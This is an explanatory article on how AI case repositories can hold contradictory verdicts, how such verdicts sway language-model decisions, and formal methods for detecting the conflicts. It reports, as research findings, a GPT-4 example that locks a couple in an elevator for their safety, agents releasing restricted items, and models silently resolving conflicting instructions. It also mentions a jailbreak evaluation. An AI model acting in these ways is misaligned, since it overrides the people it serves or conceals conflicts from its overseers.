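# Contradictory Verdicts in AI Case Repositories: How to Find Them and What to Do About Them

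## What an AI case repository stores and how its verdicts come to conflict

An AI case repository is a store of situations, each with a recorded verdict on how an AI system should act in it. A developer can show the stored cases to a model when a new situation comes up, or train the model on them. The idea comes from the common law, where courts settle a dispute partly by looking at how earlier courts settled similar ones. But two courts, or the same court at different times, may decide nearly identical disputes in opposite ways. A repository that takes its verdicts from crowds, experts and company staff can have the same problem, so a model that uses it may get conflicting verdicts on the same question.

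### Why judged cases as well as written rules

The leading developers already steer their models with written rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how the models should behave. These rules are difficult to apply. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple wanted to ride to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. Later in the story, under the same rule, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement risked doing more harm than good.

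*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disagree when they apply the same rulebook. Three models were given the whole OpenAI Model Spec and asked whether particular answers complied with it. Any two agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. Zhang and colleagues wrote their test questions to force a choice between two values, so the results describe hard questions, where developers most need guidance, and are weak evidence about everyday ones.

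Courts face the same ambiguity, but as He and colleagues point out, they limit it with a hierarchy of laws and the doctrine of *stare decisis*, which requires a court to adhere to earlier rulings. The usual AI training methods have no equivalent. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) makes a sharper criticism: annotators, the people who judge a model's answers during training, can set "precedents" at will and out of sight. On this view, AI systems already have case law, but nobody has written it down. A repository would at least let others read the decisions and object to them.

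OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a written constitution cannot foresee every case, and that real systems of government also need explicit rulings for the messy ones. The Model Spec therefore includes worked examples, usually a hard prompt with one answer that complies and one that does not. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating answer first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI keeps these examples few. An editor can check a handful of examples from one company for contradictions by eye, but could hardly do the same for thousands of verdicts from many judges.

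OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, so even a very capable model may still need rules or cases to work out the right behaviour from a goal such as "be helpful and safe". It grants that the argument for relying on intelligence alone has some force in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. The elevator story seems to support OpenAI's view, since GPT-4 did not lack information about what harm is.

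 What it lacked was a ruling on how much safety justifies locking two people in.

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, adds that cases make a model's behavior easier to predict. If a model is given only the words "justice" and "fairness", it interprets them from its training data in ways that are hard to foresee. If it is given a set of just and fair decisions, it can extend their pattern, and the people who chose the decisions have a better idea of what it will do. Caputo concedes that the model still needs some prior sense of justice to understand the cases at all. Cases are also politically attractive because people who cannot agree on a principle can often agree on what to do in a particular situation.

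Experimental support is modest. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that small open models did better with a short, general rule plus illustrative cases than with a long list of safety rules. Under one standard jailbreak attack, Deepthought-8B's harmfulness score fell from 69.3 with no safety instructions to 41.2 with the long list and 38.5 with the short rule and cases. On LLaMA-3-8B, both kinds of instruction made the attack more successful than no instructions did, though the increase was smaller with the cases. When Jin and colleagues trained the models on each kind of reasoning, the cases again produced better results on both harmlessness and helpfulness. In these comparisons, however, the rules get shorter when the cases are added, so the shorter rules may explain part of the improvement.

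### How Feng and colleagues build a repository

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed this kind of repository as a complement to written principles and tried it on legal advice. The project was based at the University of Washington, with a grant from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme. It began with 33 "seed cases", which at this stage were only questions a user might ask, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the user owns a mobile game company that has millions of American users, sells user data and runs advertisements, and asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

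In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, three or four to a group. The experts saw the questions alongside five templates for an AI's response:

- a warning that the question may violate the content policy
- a refusal that sends the user to a professional
- a general answer in broad strokes
- a specific answer that cites relevant facts, such as particular statutes
- a follow-up question

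Each expert said which templates were appropriate, meaning they would have no concerns about a member of the public reading such an answer. The group also discussed what had swayed them, and the team drew a list of "key dimensions" from these discussions. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether minors play its games and what its advertisers do with data.

GPT-4 then wrote variants of a starting question. The prompt contained the question, one dimension to vary, and a number *n* that set how many variants to write and how finely to space them. With the advertisers' data practices as the dimension and *n* = 3, GPT-4 wrote one variant in which the company's advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data and keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company.

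Feng and colleagues planned to collect verdicts from the public. A crowd worker would see one question with five responses, one per template, and rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate each response is to the worker, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Workers would receive questions at random and could take more for extra pay. They could also repair variants that make no sense. A complete entry would hold the question and a judgment of which types of response are appropriate. Feng and colleagues had tried out the earlier steps of the design, but they call this crowd workflow "proposed" in the workshop version of the paper and report no ratings in either version.

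Verdicts can easily conflict under this design. Three different workers can rate three variants that differ in a single detail, and none of them has to see what the others decided. Feng and colleagues give no rule for merging several workers' ratings into one verdict. A worker may also rate both a specific answer and a referral at 4, which gives no verdict for one over the other until somebody sets a threshold. The ratings don't include reasons, so it is hard to tell later whether two workers disagreed about the law, the risk or the meaning of "appropriate".

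Two of the team's members, Chen and Zhang, had already tested past decisions as a guide for people and language models in *Case Law Grounding* (2023). Several systems built since then produce policies or instructions, and use cases mainly to improve them. *PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a tool that helps communities draft policies by deliberating over concrete cases. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor, built after a 15-week study with OpenAI and nine mental health experts, in which experts draft a policy together and immediately try it on scenarios. Twenty-two experts in law and mental health tested it. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates cases likely to expose disagreement about how a community's bot should behave, which ran on six Discord servers for five days. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo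 and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider effort to borrow from law, and groups case repositories with methods of legal reasoning rather than with attempts to make AI obey the law's content.

### The vocabulary of precedent

A precedent is a stored case that counts as a reason to decide a later, similar case the same way. Legal philosophers often define the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses "precedent" for following an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, and "analogy" for following it because they are similar. Users rarely ask the same question in the same circumstances, so the wider sense is more useful for a repository. A precedent is binding if the later decision must follow it. A case that a developer only shows to a model as an example is not binding.

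The deciding body is whoever issued the verdict: a crowd, an expert panel, the developer. It plays the part of a court.

A factor is a fact that always favours the same one of two possible verdicts. The dimensions from the workshops are not yet factors. "Location of operation", for example, might favour caution or candour depending on the place. Somebody has to turn it into a fact that always favours one of them, such as "the user has named their state".

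Distinguishing a precedent means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The precedent still applies to other cases. Overruling a precedent means declaring that it no longer counts as precedent. Only a body with the authority to overrule can do this.

### An invented repository

In an invented example, an assistant that receives legal questions can either give a specific legal answer (S) or refer the user to a lawyer (R). Two factors favour S: the law on the point is settled (s1), and the user has named their state (s2). Two favour R: a court deadline is near (r1), and a minor is involved (r2). The repository holds three cases.

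| Case | Deciding body | Month | Factors for S | Factors for R | Verdict | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crowd | January | s1 | r1 | S | s1 |
| 2 | Expert panel | March | s1, s2 | r1 | R | r1 |
| 3 | Crowd | June | s1 | r1, r2 | R | r1 |

The core of each entry follows a standard format from research on legal reasoning. In *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a precedent consists of the facts, the outcome and a reason, which is the set of factors that the judge thought sufficient for that outcome despite all the factors against it. Each entry also records the deciding body and the date, which matter when someone has to choose between two verdicts.

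Cases 1 and 2 conflict. In January the crowd held that settled law justified a specific answer in Case 1 even though a deadline was near. Case 2 has the same settled law and deadline, and its user also named their state, which can only strengthen the argument for a specific answer. The panel nevertheless chose referral. If the crowd was right, the panel should have chosen a specific answer too, and if the panel was right, the crowd should have chosen referral, since its user had not even named their state.

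Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, "from the stronger". The pair is an a fortiori contradiction, meaning that the two cases have opposite verdicts and one is at least as strong as the other for the verdict it did not get. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) contains an example with the same structure, in which one precedent would decide a third dispute for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. The invented assistant would face the same conflict with its next user who has a settled question and a near deadline, because Case 1 calls for an answer and Case 2 for a referral.

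It is less clear whether Case 3 contradicts Case 1. Case 3 involves a minor, which could explain why the crowd chose referral in June after choosing an answer in January. But the crowd gave the deadline as its reason, and in January it had held that settled law outweighed a deadline. The answer depends on whether the recorded reason counts or only the facts and the outcome, and formal tests differ on this. The entries also don't show why the panel departed from the crowd in March. The panel may have known something that no factor captures, or it may never have seen Case 1.

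### Three things called inconsistency

People use the word "inconsistency" for at least three problems. One is opposite verdicts on the same case. If two crowd workers receive the exact facts of Case 1, and one chooses an answer while the other chooses referral, no difference in the facts can reconcile their verdicts.

Another is opposite verdicts on similar cases, as with Cases 1 and 2. Here the facts differ, and the question is whether the difference could justify the change of verdict. In Cases 1 and 2 it could not, because the only difference would support a change in the opposite direction.

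A verdict can also conflict with a written rule. Suppose the developer's rules require the assistant to refer every user whose court deadline is near. Case 1 would then break the rule even if it were the only case in the repository, so comparing cases would never reveal the conflict. The solution may be to rewrite the rule, as He and colleagues do. For a repository, the term "contradictory verdicts" means opposite verdicts on the same case or on similar cases.

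Whether two cases count as the same or only similar depends on what their entries record. If the entries for Cases 1 and 2 didn't record whether the user named a state, both would read "settled law, deadline near", and they would look like one case with two opposite verdicts.

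## What conflicting or wrong precedents do to a language model's decisions

Contradictions in a repository matter only if stored verdicts change what a model decides. Experiments show that stored verdicts do change decisions, and that they have the most influence when the stored case closely resembles the new one. There is less evidence on what a model does when its precedents conflict.

### Case law grounding

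Chen and Zhang's method, case law grounding, has three steps. First, the system turns each case description into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the past cases nearest to the new one. Next, a person or a model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply because it differs in some critical respect. This is a form of distinguishing, though nobody has to write down the reason. Finally, the most common verdict among the precedents becomes the decision.

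Chen and Zhang tested the method on five groups. For three Reddit communities, the task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and the right answer was what the moderators had done. For two groups of social media users, one of which had been the target of toxic posts, the task was to rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the group's average rating. The 95 participants worked either from written guidelines or from 15 retrieved cases. GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks under both conditions.

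In four of the five groups, cases beat guidelines by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for the model. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers to judge their conduct in personal conflicts. The gains there were 3.3 points for people and 10.6 for the model, neither statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's moderators tolerate ambiguous comments anyway, which leaves less for precedents to clear up.

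Some of the human results are based on few comments. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch. In the Reddit tasks, "accuracy" means agreement with the moderators, so a method that copied their inconsistencies would score well.

The participants who saw cases also gave a final decision that could depart from the precedents they had selected. In the four groups where the method had helped, decisions were significantly more accurate than those based on guidelines only when the selected precedents were binding. The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where the final decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. "Binding" is weaker here than in a court, since participants chose which cases would bind them.

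Chen and Zhang tested free decisions only with people, because a prompt with all the precedents would not fit into the model's context window. The model assessed each retrieved case separately, so no prompt contained two conflicting precedents. The count settled any conflict between them.

### What a vote does with a contradiction

The method assumes that stored verdicts are right. Chen and Zhang call them a "reliable source of truth" and explain in an appendix what happens when they conflict. If two verdicts are equally common among the selected precedents, the system adopts the verdict of the case nearest to the new one. If nobody has marked any case as a precedent, all the retrieved cases tie at zero votes, so the system again adopts the nearest case's verdict. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that in law such a conflict would call for more reasoning. Formal theories of precedent have more careful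 rules for deciding under conflict.

This tie-break gives odd results in the invented repository. Suppose a new user has a settled question and a near deadline, and the selector marks Cases 1 and 2 as precedents, so the vote is tied. Case 1 has the same facts as the new case, so if it is also the nearest in the embedding, the user gets a specific answer. If the user also names their state, Case 2 becomes the nearest and the assistant refers them to a lawyer, even though naming the state favours a specific answer. If the selector marks Case 3 as well, referral wins by two votes to one whether or not the user names their state.

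A newer moderation system uses no language model in its final step. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a method built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that retrieves up to 16 past posts. Each one that is similar enough to the new post votes for its own label. Average similarity breaks ties, and a human reviews any that remain. With 40,000 stored cases, Lu and colleagues saw no ties for first place, but the cases may still have disagreed, since a nine-to-seven vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

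Lu and colleagues also simulated a policy change that relabelled 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. After they updated the library, without retraining, average precision (the share of posts given a label that deserved it) fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. The decisions followed the new labels, and would presumably follow wrong labels just as readily. Lu and colleagues warn that a labelling error shared by many nearly identical cases can overwhelm the vote. This is a problem for the design of Feng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 deliberately writes variants that differ in one detail, because a worker who misjudges several of them for the same reason gives that mistake several votes.

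### Changing the verdict and keeping the facts

Many systems put the retrieved cases into the model's prompt and let it decide. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the recorded verdicts affect those decisions. In one example, a customer asks the games shop Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, after an update removed an advertised feature. The policy guarantees a refund only for less than two hours of play, but allows discretion beyond that. The prompt also included three similar past requests. When all three were recorded as denied, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries. When Yao and colleagues changed only those three verdicts to approvals, it approved the refund in all six.

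The main experiment used 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. All were close calls that DeepSeek had approved in some preliminary tries and denied in others. For each request, one of the researchers wrote six near-copies, each with one to five details changed. Under the rules, three deserved approval and three deserved denial. The model saw one set of three at a time, with the verdicts recorded as all approvals, all denials, or not at all. It was instructed to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts of the new request.

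The table gives the percentage of requests that DeepSeek approved. Without any precedents, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded verdicts | Precedents that deserve approval | Precedents that deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| All denied | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Changing the precedents' verdicts from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 41.7 points on average (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). The precedents' facts had the opposite effect. When the model saw no verdicts, its approval rate was 26.2 points lower with precedents that deserved approval than with precedents that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 and 21.0 points. Yao and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 only on invented policies and only for the effect of verdicts, which was 30.9 points.

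Wrong verdicts produced both the highest and lowest approval rates in the table. Precedents in which a request was wrongly approved raised the rate to 73.6%, and those in which a request was wrongly denied lowered it to 5.6%. Correct approvals and correct denials led to rates only 15.4 points apart. The effects of a correct verdict and the facts behind it partly cancel out because they push the model in opposite directions, whereas a wrong verdict pushes it in the same direction as the facts.

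This looks a lot like a fortiori reasoning. If the shop refunded customers with weaker claims, it should refund this one too, and if it refused customers with stronger claims, it should refuse this one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the facts had their effect even when the model was shown no verdicts. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may also use the approvable precedents to work out what the new request lacks, or that the request may simply look worse beside them.

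Either way, the facts do more than move decisions towards the right answer. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests the annotators would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny.

The effect of the verdicts is harder to call a mistake, because a record of past approvals is a fair reason to approve where a policy leaves room for discretion. The experiment shows that models give recorded verdicts a lot of weight, even when instructed to apply the rules. This becomes a problem when the record is wrong or contradicts itself.

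### When the influence is weaker

A precedent's verdict affects a model's decision much more when the precedent closely resembles the new request. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues gave each request either its own near-copies or those of another request under the same policy. Changing the verdicts moved approval by 42.7 points with the request's own near-copies and by 9.0 points with the others, and the interval for the smaller effect reached zero. The facts had about the same effect in both conditions. A wrong verdict in a repository is therefore likely to distort decisions mainly in new cases that closely match it. A densely filled repository will supply close matches more often, which makes it more useful but also more exposed to this problem.

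The main result is probably larger than it would be for ordinary requests, because the requests were chosen as close calls. On 72 other cases, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, the precedents' verdicts changed the approval rate by only 4.0 points. But those cases came with precedents from other requests, which had a small effect on the close calls too. Luna's results suggest that near-copies can also overturn steadier decisions. Without precedents, Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six tries, and the verdicts still changed the approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points.

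Letting the model reason before answering helped somewhat. On the invented policies, the effect of the verdicts on DeepSeek fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Reasoning also made the model much less likely to approve anything, so part of the fall may not come from better use of precedents.

### Re-deciding stored cases before showing them

An obvious safeguard is to check a stored verdict before the model sees it. Yao and colleagues had a second model call, the verifier, decide each retrieved case from its facts alone, then showed the model that decision instead of the stored verdict. They tried DeepSeek and Haiku as verifiers. Each either checked all three retrieved cases separately or screened them together and then separately checked only the doubtful ones. The store held 468 cases under invented policies, and the researchers reversed up to half of the verdicts.

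Reversing a quarter of the verdicts at random moved DeepSeek's decisions 15.7 points toward the reversed verdicts. The check was meant to reduce this shift by at least 70%. Its four versions reduced it by an estimated 31% to 50%, with enough uncertainty that the true reduction could have been zero.

That measure also counts verifiers' own mistakes, including those about cases whose stored verdicts were right. In an unplanned analysis, Yao and colleagues counted only movement toward the reversed verdicts, relative to decisions made with a clean store, for both random errors and errors placed in the cases that the search ranked highest. The table shows the results in percentage points when a quarter of the store was wrong.

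| What the model saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored verdicts | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored verdicts, with an instruction to re-derive them | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Facts without verdicts | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Re-decided verdicts (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 |

By this measure, re-deciding the verdicts removed most of the damage. Asking the model to check the verdicts itself, in the same prompt, barely helped with errors in the top-ranked cases. For random errors, hiding the verdicts worked about as well as re-deciding them and needed no extra model calls.

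These figures probably overstate how well the method works. DeepSeek had confirmed many of the verdicts in the store, so it was likely to reproduce them as a verifier. Even with a clean store, 21.6% to 30.4% of decisions made with the verifiers differed from those based on the stored verdicts, while running the model again changed 14.7%.

DeepSeek was more accurate with precedents than without them, even when a quarter of the verdicts in the store were wrong. On 44 requests whose answers were fixed by the rules, it was right 89.4% of the time without precedents and 94.7% of the time with them.

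Re-deciding has a more basic limitation in an AI case repository, because developers collect cases largely to cover what the rules don't settle. A verifier can catch a verdict that breaks a clear rule, such as a refund for something the policy excludes. But if it re-decided Case 2 and chose a specific answer, it would replace the expert panel's judgment with the model's, and nobody would know whether the panel had made a mistake or had seen a risk that the model missed.

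### Precedents that disagree in the same prompt

In the main experiments of Yao and colleagues, all three precedents carried the same verdict. The test of re-deciding included mixed sets, but the researchers did not analyse them separately, and their measure counted a set as zero when its errors cancelled out. So a developer can't learn from these results what a model would do with Cases 1 and 2 side by side.

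The closest evidence comes from puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few worked examples. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave such puzzles to four small open models in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. In one task, the examples used an unknown arithmetic operation, such as addition. They then changed one example to follow a different operation, such as multiplication. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. It still fell when there were seven correct examples and only one wrong one.

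When the altered example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer usually followed the minority rule (81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). The damage also depended on the altered example's position in the list, although its position carried no information. Jiao and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and found that the middle layers represented both rules and that the models settled on an answer only in the late layers.

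A simple vote would have solved these puzzles correctly, which supports counting verdicts outside the model, as Chen and Zhang do. But the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and the puzzles came with no written policy that could settle the conflict, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a current frontier model applying a real policy. It would still be wise to test whether the order of the precedents changes the decision.

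A model may also resolve a conflict without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received two incompatible descriptions of the persona they should adopt. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both descriptions could be satisfied, but in only 22% when carrying out an ordinary task. The experiment used conflicting instructions, and precedents may work differently, but a developer probably shouldn't rely on a model's answers to reveal contradictions in the repository.

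Even correct and consistent verdicts can mislead a model that fails to distinguish cases. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents deciding which items in a queue they could release. In every model tested, after an agent had correctly released an unrestricted item, it was more likely to release a restricted one that looked similar. Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of the effect, and it worked better than repeating the rule where the researchers compared the two. For a repository, this suggests putting the decisive facts of the new case next to those of the precedent, so that the model doesn't have to identify the difference.

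### When wrong decisions go back into the store

The damage can grow if the system saves its own decisions as new cases. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its errors. One agent, which answered questions about health records, was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory of 100 examples. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it saved everything it did, but rose to 38.9% when it saved only answers that matched the known correct ones. When a language model chose which answers to save, accuracy was 31.4%.

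Those tasks had correct answers to check against, but disputes about how an assistant should behave often don't. Without such answers, a developer has good reason to keep the model's own decisions out of the repository until a deciding body has reviewed them.

Deleting the original mistake may not be enough, because later records may repeat it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty lesson in an agent's memory can shape its later actions, and how the agent can derive the same lesson again from those actions. If the invented assistant had saved its own decisions since January, withdrawing Case 1 would still leave in its records every specific answer it had given by following Case 1.

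## Finding contradictions when cases are written as lists of factors

If the entries are lists of factors, as in the invented repository, a program can compare the lists and report every pair of cases that conflict. The tests for conflict come from research on AI and law. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) attributes them to the philosopher John Horty, who proposed two formal models of precedent. The result model uses only each case's factors and outcome, while the reason model also uses the reason the judge gave. The two models give different results for Case 3.

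### The result model

Take two situations, A and B. B is at least as strong as A for a specific answer if B has every factor for a specific answer that A has, and no factor for referral that A lacks. Write S(A) for the factors in A that favour a specific answer, R(A) for those that favour referral, and ⊆ for "is contained in". The definition is then:

S(A) ⊆ S(B) and R(B) ⊆ R(A)

For referral, S and R change places.

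A judge who chose a specific answer in A has in effect held that S(A) outweighs R(A). If B is at least as strong for a specific answer, B should get one too, and A "forces" that verdict in B. A repository is inconsistent if one case forces the opposite of another case's recorded verdict. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), shows that a program can detect inconsistency by comparing only pairs of cases. The program checks whether both containments hold for each case A with verdict S and each case B with verdict R.

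| Pair | S-factors of Case 1 all in the other case? | R-factors of the other case all in Case 1? | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {s1} ⊆ {s1, s2}: yes | {r1} ⊆ {r1}: yes | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | {s1} ⊆ {s1}: yes | {r1, r2} ⊆ {r1}: no | No |

Cases 2 and 3 have the same verdict, so they cannot contradict each other.

The same definitions show how many situations each verdict decides. Four factors allow 16 different situations. Case 1 forces a specific answer in the four where the law is settled and no minor is involved. Case 2 forces referral in the eight where a deadline is near, because the panel chose referral even though the user had every factor that favours a specific answer. Two situations fall under both cases: settled law, a near deadline and no minor, with or without the state named. Six fall under neither. The panel probably didn't realise that its verdict in Case 2 decided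 every situation with a near deadline.

Liu and colleagues prove that a repository is consistent exactly when some decision rule covering every possible combination of factors agrees with all the recorded verdicts and respects a fortiori reasoning. The rule may leave some combinations undecided. No such rule exists for Cases 1 and 2, so a model trained on them can reproduce both verdicts only by violating a fortiori reasoning.

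So far, a factor missing from the list has counted as absent, but in a real repository it may only mean that nobody asked about it. Van Woerkom therefore also considers entries in which a factor can be present, absent or unknown, and finds that two such entries can conflict without either one forcing the other. Suppose one entry records only that the law is settled and a deadline is near, with verdict S, and another records only that the user named their state and a minor is involved, with verdict R. Neither entry forces anything in the other, but a user with all four features would get both verdicts. Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen". A program can find it by checking whether any factor must be present for one verdict to apply and absent for the other. If there is no such factor, some possible user would get both verdicts.

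### The reason model

In the reason model, a judge who decides a case ranks the winning reason above every set of opposing factors present in that case. Any larger set of factors that includes the winning reason also ranks above those opposing sets. An inconsistency is a pair of reasons in which each ranks above the other.

According to its recorded reasons, the crowd ranked {s1} above {r1} in Case 1 but {r1} above {s1} in Case 3, so the two cases conflict even though they passed the result-model test. The minor does not change this, because the deadline is the only recorded reason in Case 3.

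Two cases with opposite verdicts conflict exactly when each case's winning reason is also present in the other. For example, Cases 1 and 3 conflict because their winning reasons, settled law and the deadline, are present in both cases.

Every contradiction in the result model is also a contradiction in the reason model. Suppose A has verdict S for reason U, B has verdict R for reason V, and the two contradict each other in the result model. U is part of S(A), and S(A) ⊆ S(B), so U is present in B. V is part of R(B), and R(B) ⊆ R(A), so V is present in A. Each reason is present in the other case, so the cases also contradict each other in the reason model. The reverse does not hold, since Cases 1 and 3 conflict only in the reason model.

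By this test, if the facts and verdicts stay the same, recording reasons never removes a contradiction and sometimes creates one. A fuller reason can prevent only the contradictions that recording reasons would create. If the crowd had given the deadline and the minor together as its reason in Case 3, Case 1 would not have contained that full reason, and the two cases would not conflict. This would not work for Case 2, where the deadline was the only factor for referral.

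The two models are so closely related that one program can run both tests. Liu and colleagues treat the result model as the special case in which every judge's reason consists of all the factors on the winning side. Van Woerkom converts in the other direction by deleting from each case the winning-side factors that the reason leaves out, then running the result-model test. Without the minor, Case 3 becomes "settled law, deadline near, refer", which has the same facts as Case 1 and the opposite verdict.

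Under the reason model, a short reason can commit judges to more than they meant. A rater who types "deadline" has committed to more than one who types "deadline, and a child is involved", though the first may simply have been in a hurry. Contradictions found with the result model are therefore more reliable. The additional ones found with the reason model are better treated as questions for the judges, who can say whether they meant that a deadline alone outweighs settled law. Crowd workers in Feng and colleagues' design give ratings without reasons, so only the result model would be usable there.

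Either test can also check a verdict before it enters the repository. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with disputes over trade secrets. In one precedent, the plaintiff won because the defendant had obtained the secret by deception. The plaintiff had also taken security measures, but the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders, which both favoured the defendant. A new dispute has the same factors except the disclosure, so a decision for the defendant would contradict the precedent. If the new dispute instead involves a bribed employee and a product that anyone could reverse-engineer, the court could decide either way without contradicting the precedent. Running the same check in March would have flagged Case 2 while the panel was still available to explain it.

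### What the check costs

Applying the reason model's definition directly is slow. With *m* factors on one side and *n* on the other, there are 2^*m* × 2^*n* = 2^(*m*+*n*) pairs of opposing reasons to compare, as Canavotto (2022) points out in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. Twenty factors on each side give about 1.1 trillion pairs.

The test for pairs of cases avoids this because it compares only the reasons that judges gave. With *p* cases on one side and *q* on the other, it needs *p* × *q* comparisons. A repository of 10,000 cases, split evenly, needs 25 million, which is little work for an ordinary computer. When a new verdict arrives, the program compares it only with the 5,000 cases on the other side. Canavotto finds a similar shortcut for a more lenient rule, which admits a verdict to an inconsistent repository if the verdict creates no new inconsistency.

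So computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Someone still has to read thousands of entries and decide which factors each one contains, which will take far longer.

### Facts that come in degrees

A factor is either present or absent, but many relevant facts are matters of degree, such as whether a deadline is two days away or thirteen. Horty developed a version of the result model for such facts, which Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues use in a 2024 article also titled *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*. This version replaces factors with dimensions, each of which is a set of possible values ordered by how strongly they favour a given verdict. One situation is at least as strong as another for a verdict if it is at least as strong on every dimension.

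The article's running example is a judgment of whether a convicted person is at high or low risk of reoffending. Youth and prior offences both favour "high". If somebody judged a 30-year-old with five prior offences to be high risk, a 24-year-old with ten must be high risk too. The table shows the article's six cases, with the results of the test added in the last two columns.

| Age | Prior offences | Verdict | Contradicted by | Landmark? |
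|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | Low | None | Yes |
| 35 | 5 | Low | Age 40, 3 priors | Yes |
| 45 | 4 | Low | None | No |
| 30 | 2 | High | None | Yes |
| 35 | 7 | High | None | No |
| 40 | 3 | High | Age 35, 5 priors | Yes |

The 35-year-old with five prior offences is younger and has more offences than the 40-year-old with three, yet got the lower rating, so these two cases contradict each other. No case contradicts any of the other four. Van Woerkom and colleagues measure consistency as the percentage of cases that no other case contradicts, which here is four out of six, or 67%.

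A case is a landmark if no other case with the same verdict forces its verdict. The 45-year-old with four priors is not a landmark, because the low rating of the 35-year-old with five forces a low rating for anyone older with fewer priors. Deleting every case that isn't a landmark would leave all the forced verdicts unchanged. Landmarks are a good place for reviewers to start, because if any case contradicts another, at least one landmark also contradicts another case. In the invented repository, under the result model, the landmarks are Cases 1 and 2.

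The percentage measures how many cases are involved in contradictions, which may be far more than the smallest number of verdicts someone would have to withdraw to remove them. Only one of the three invented cases is consistent under the result model, and none is under the reason model, but withdrawing Case 1 would make the repository fully consistent under either.

Recording a graded fact as a yes-or-no factor can also create contradictions. Van Woerkom proves that grouping the values of a dimension into bins can lower a repository's consistency but never raise it. Suppose the deadline was thirteen days away in Case 1 and two days away in Case 2. The cases contradict each other only because both deadlines were recorded as "near". Recording the number of days removes the contradiction, because it shows that the panel had a stronger reason for referral than the crowd did. Developers should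 therefore keep the finest measurement they have, even if the judges think in broad categories.

Van Woerkom and colleagues implemented the dimensional model with Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. For complete entries, comparing pairs is enough to find contradictions, but Z3 can also check every possible situation, including those that nobody has submitted yet. One formula describes the situations in which the repository forces one verdict, and another describes those in which it forces the opposite. If both formulas can be true of the same situation, Z3 returns an example.

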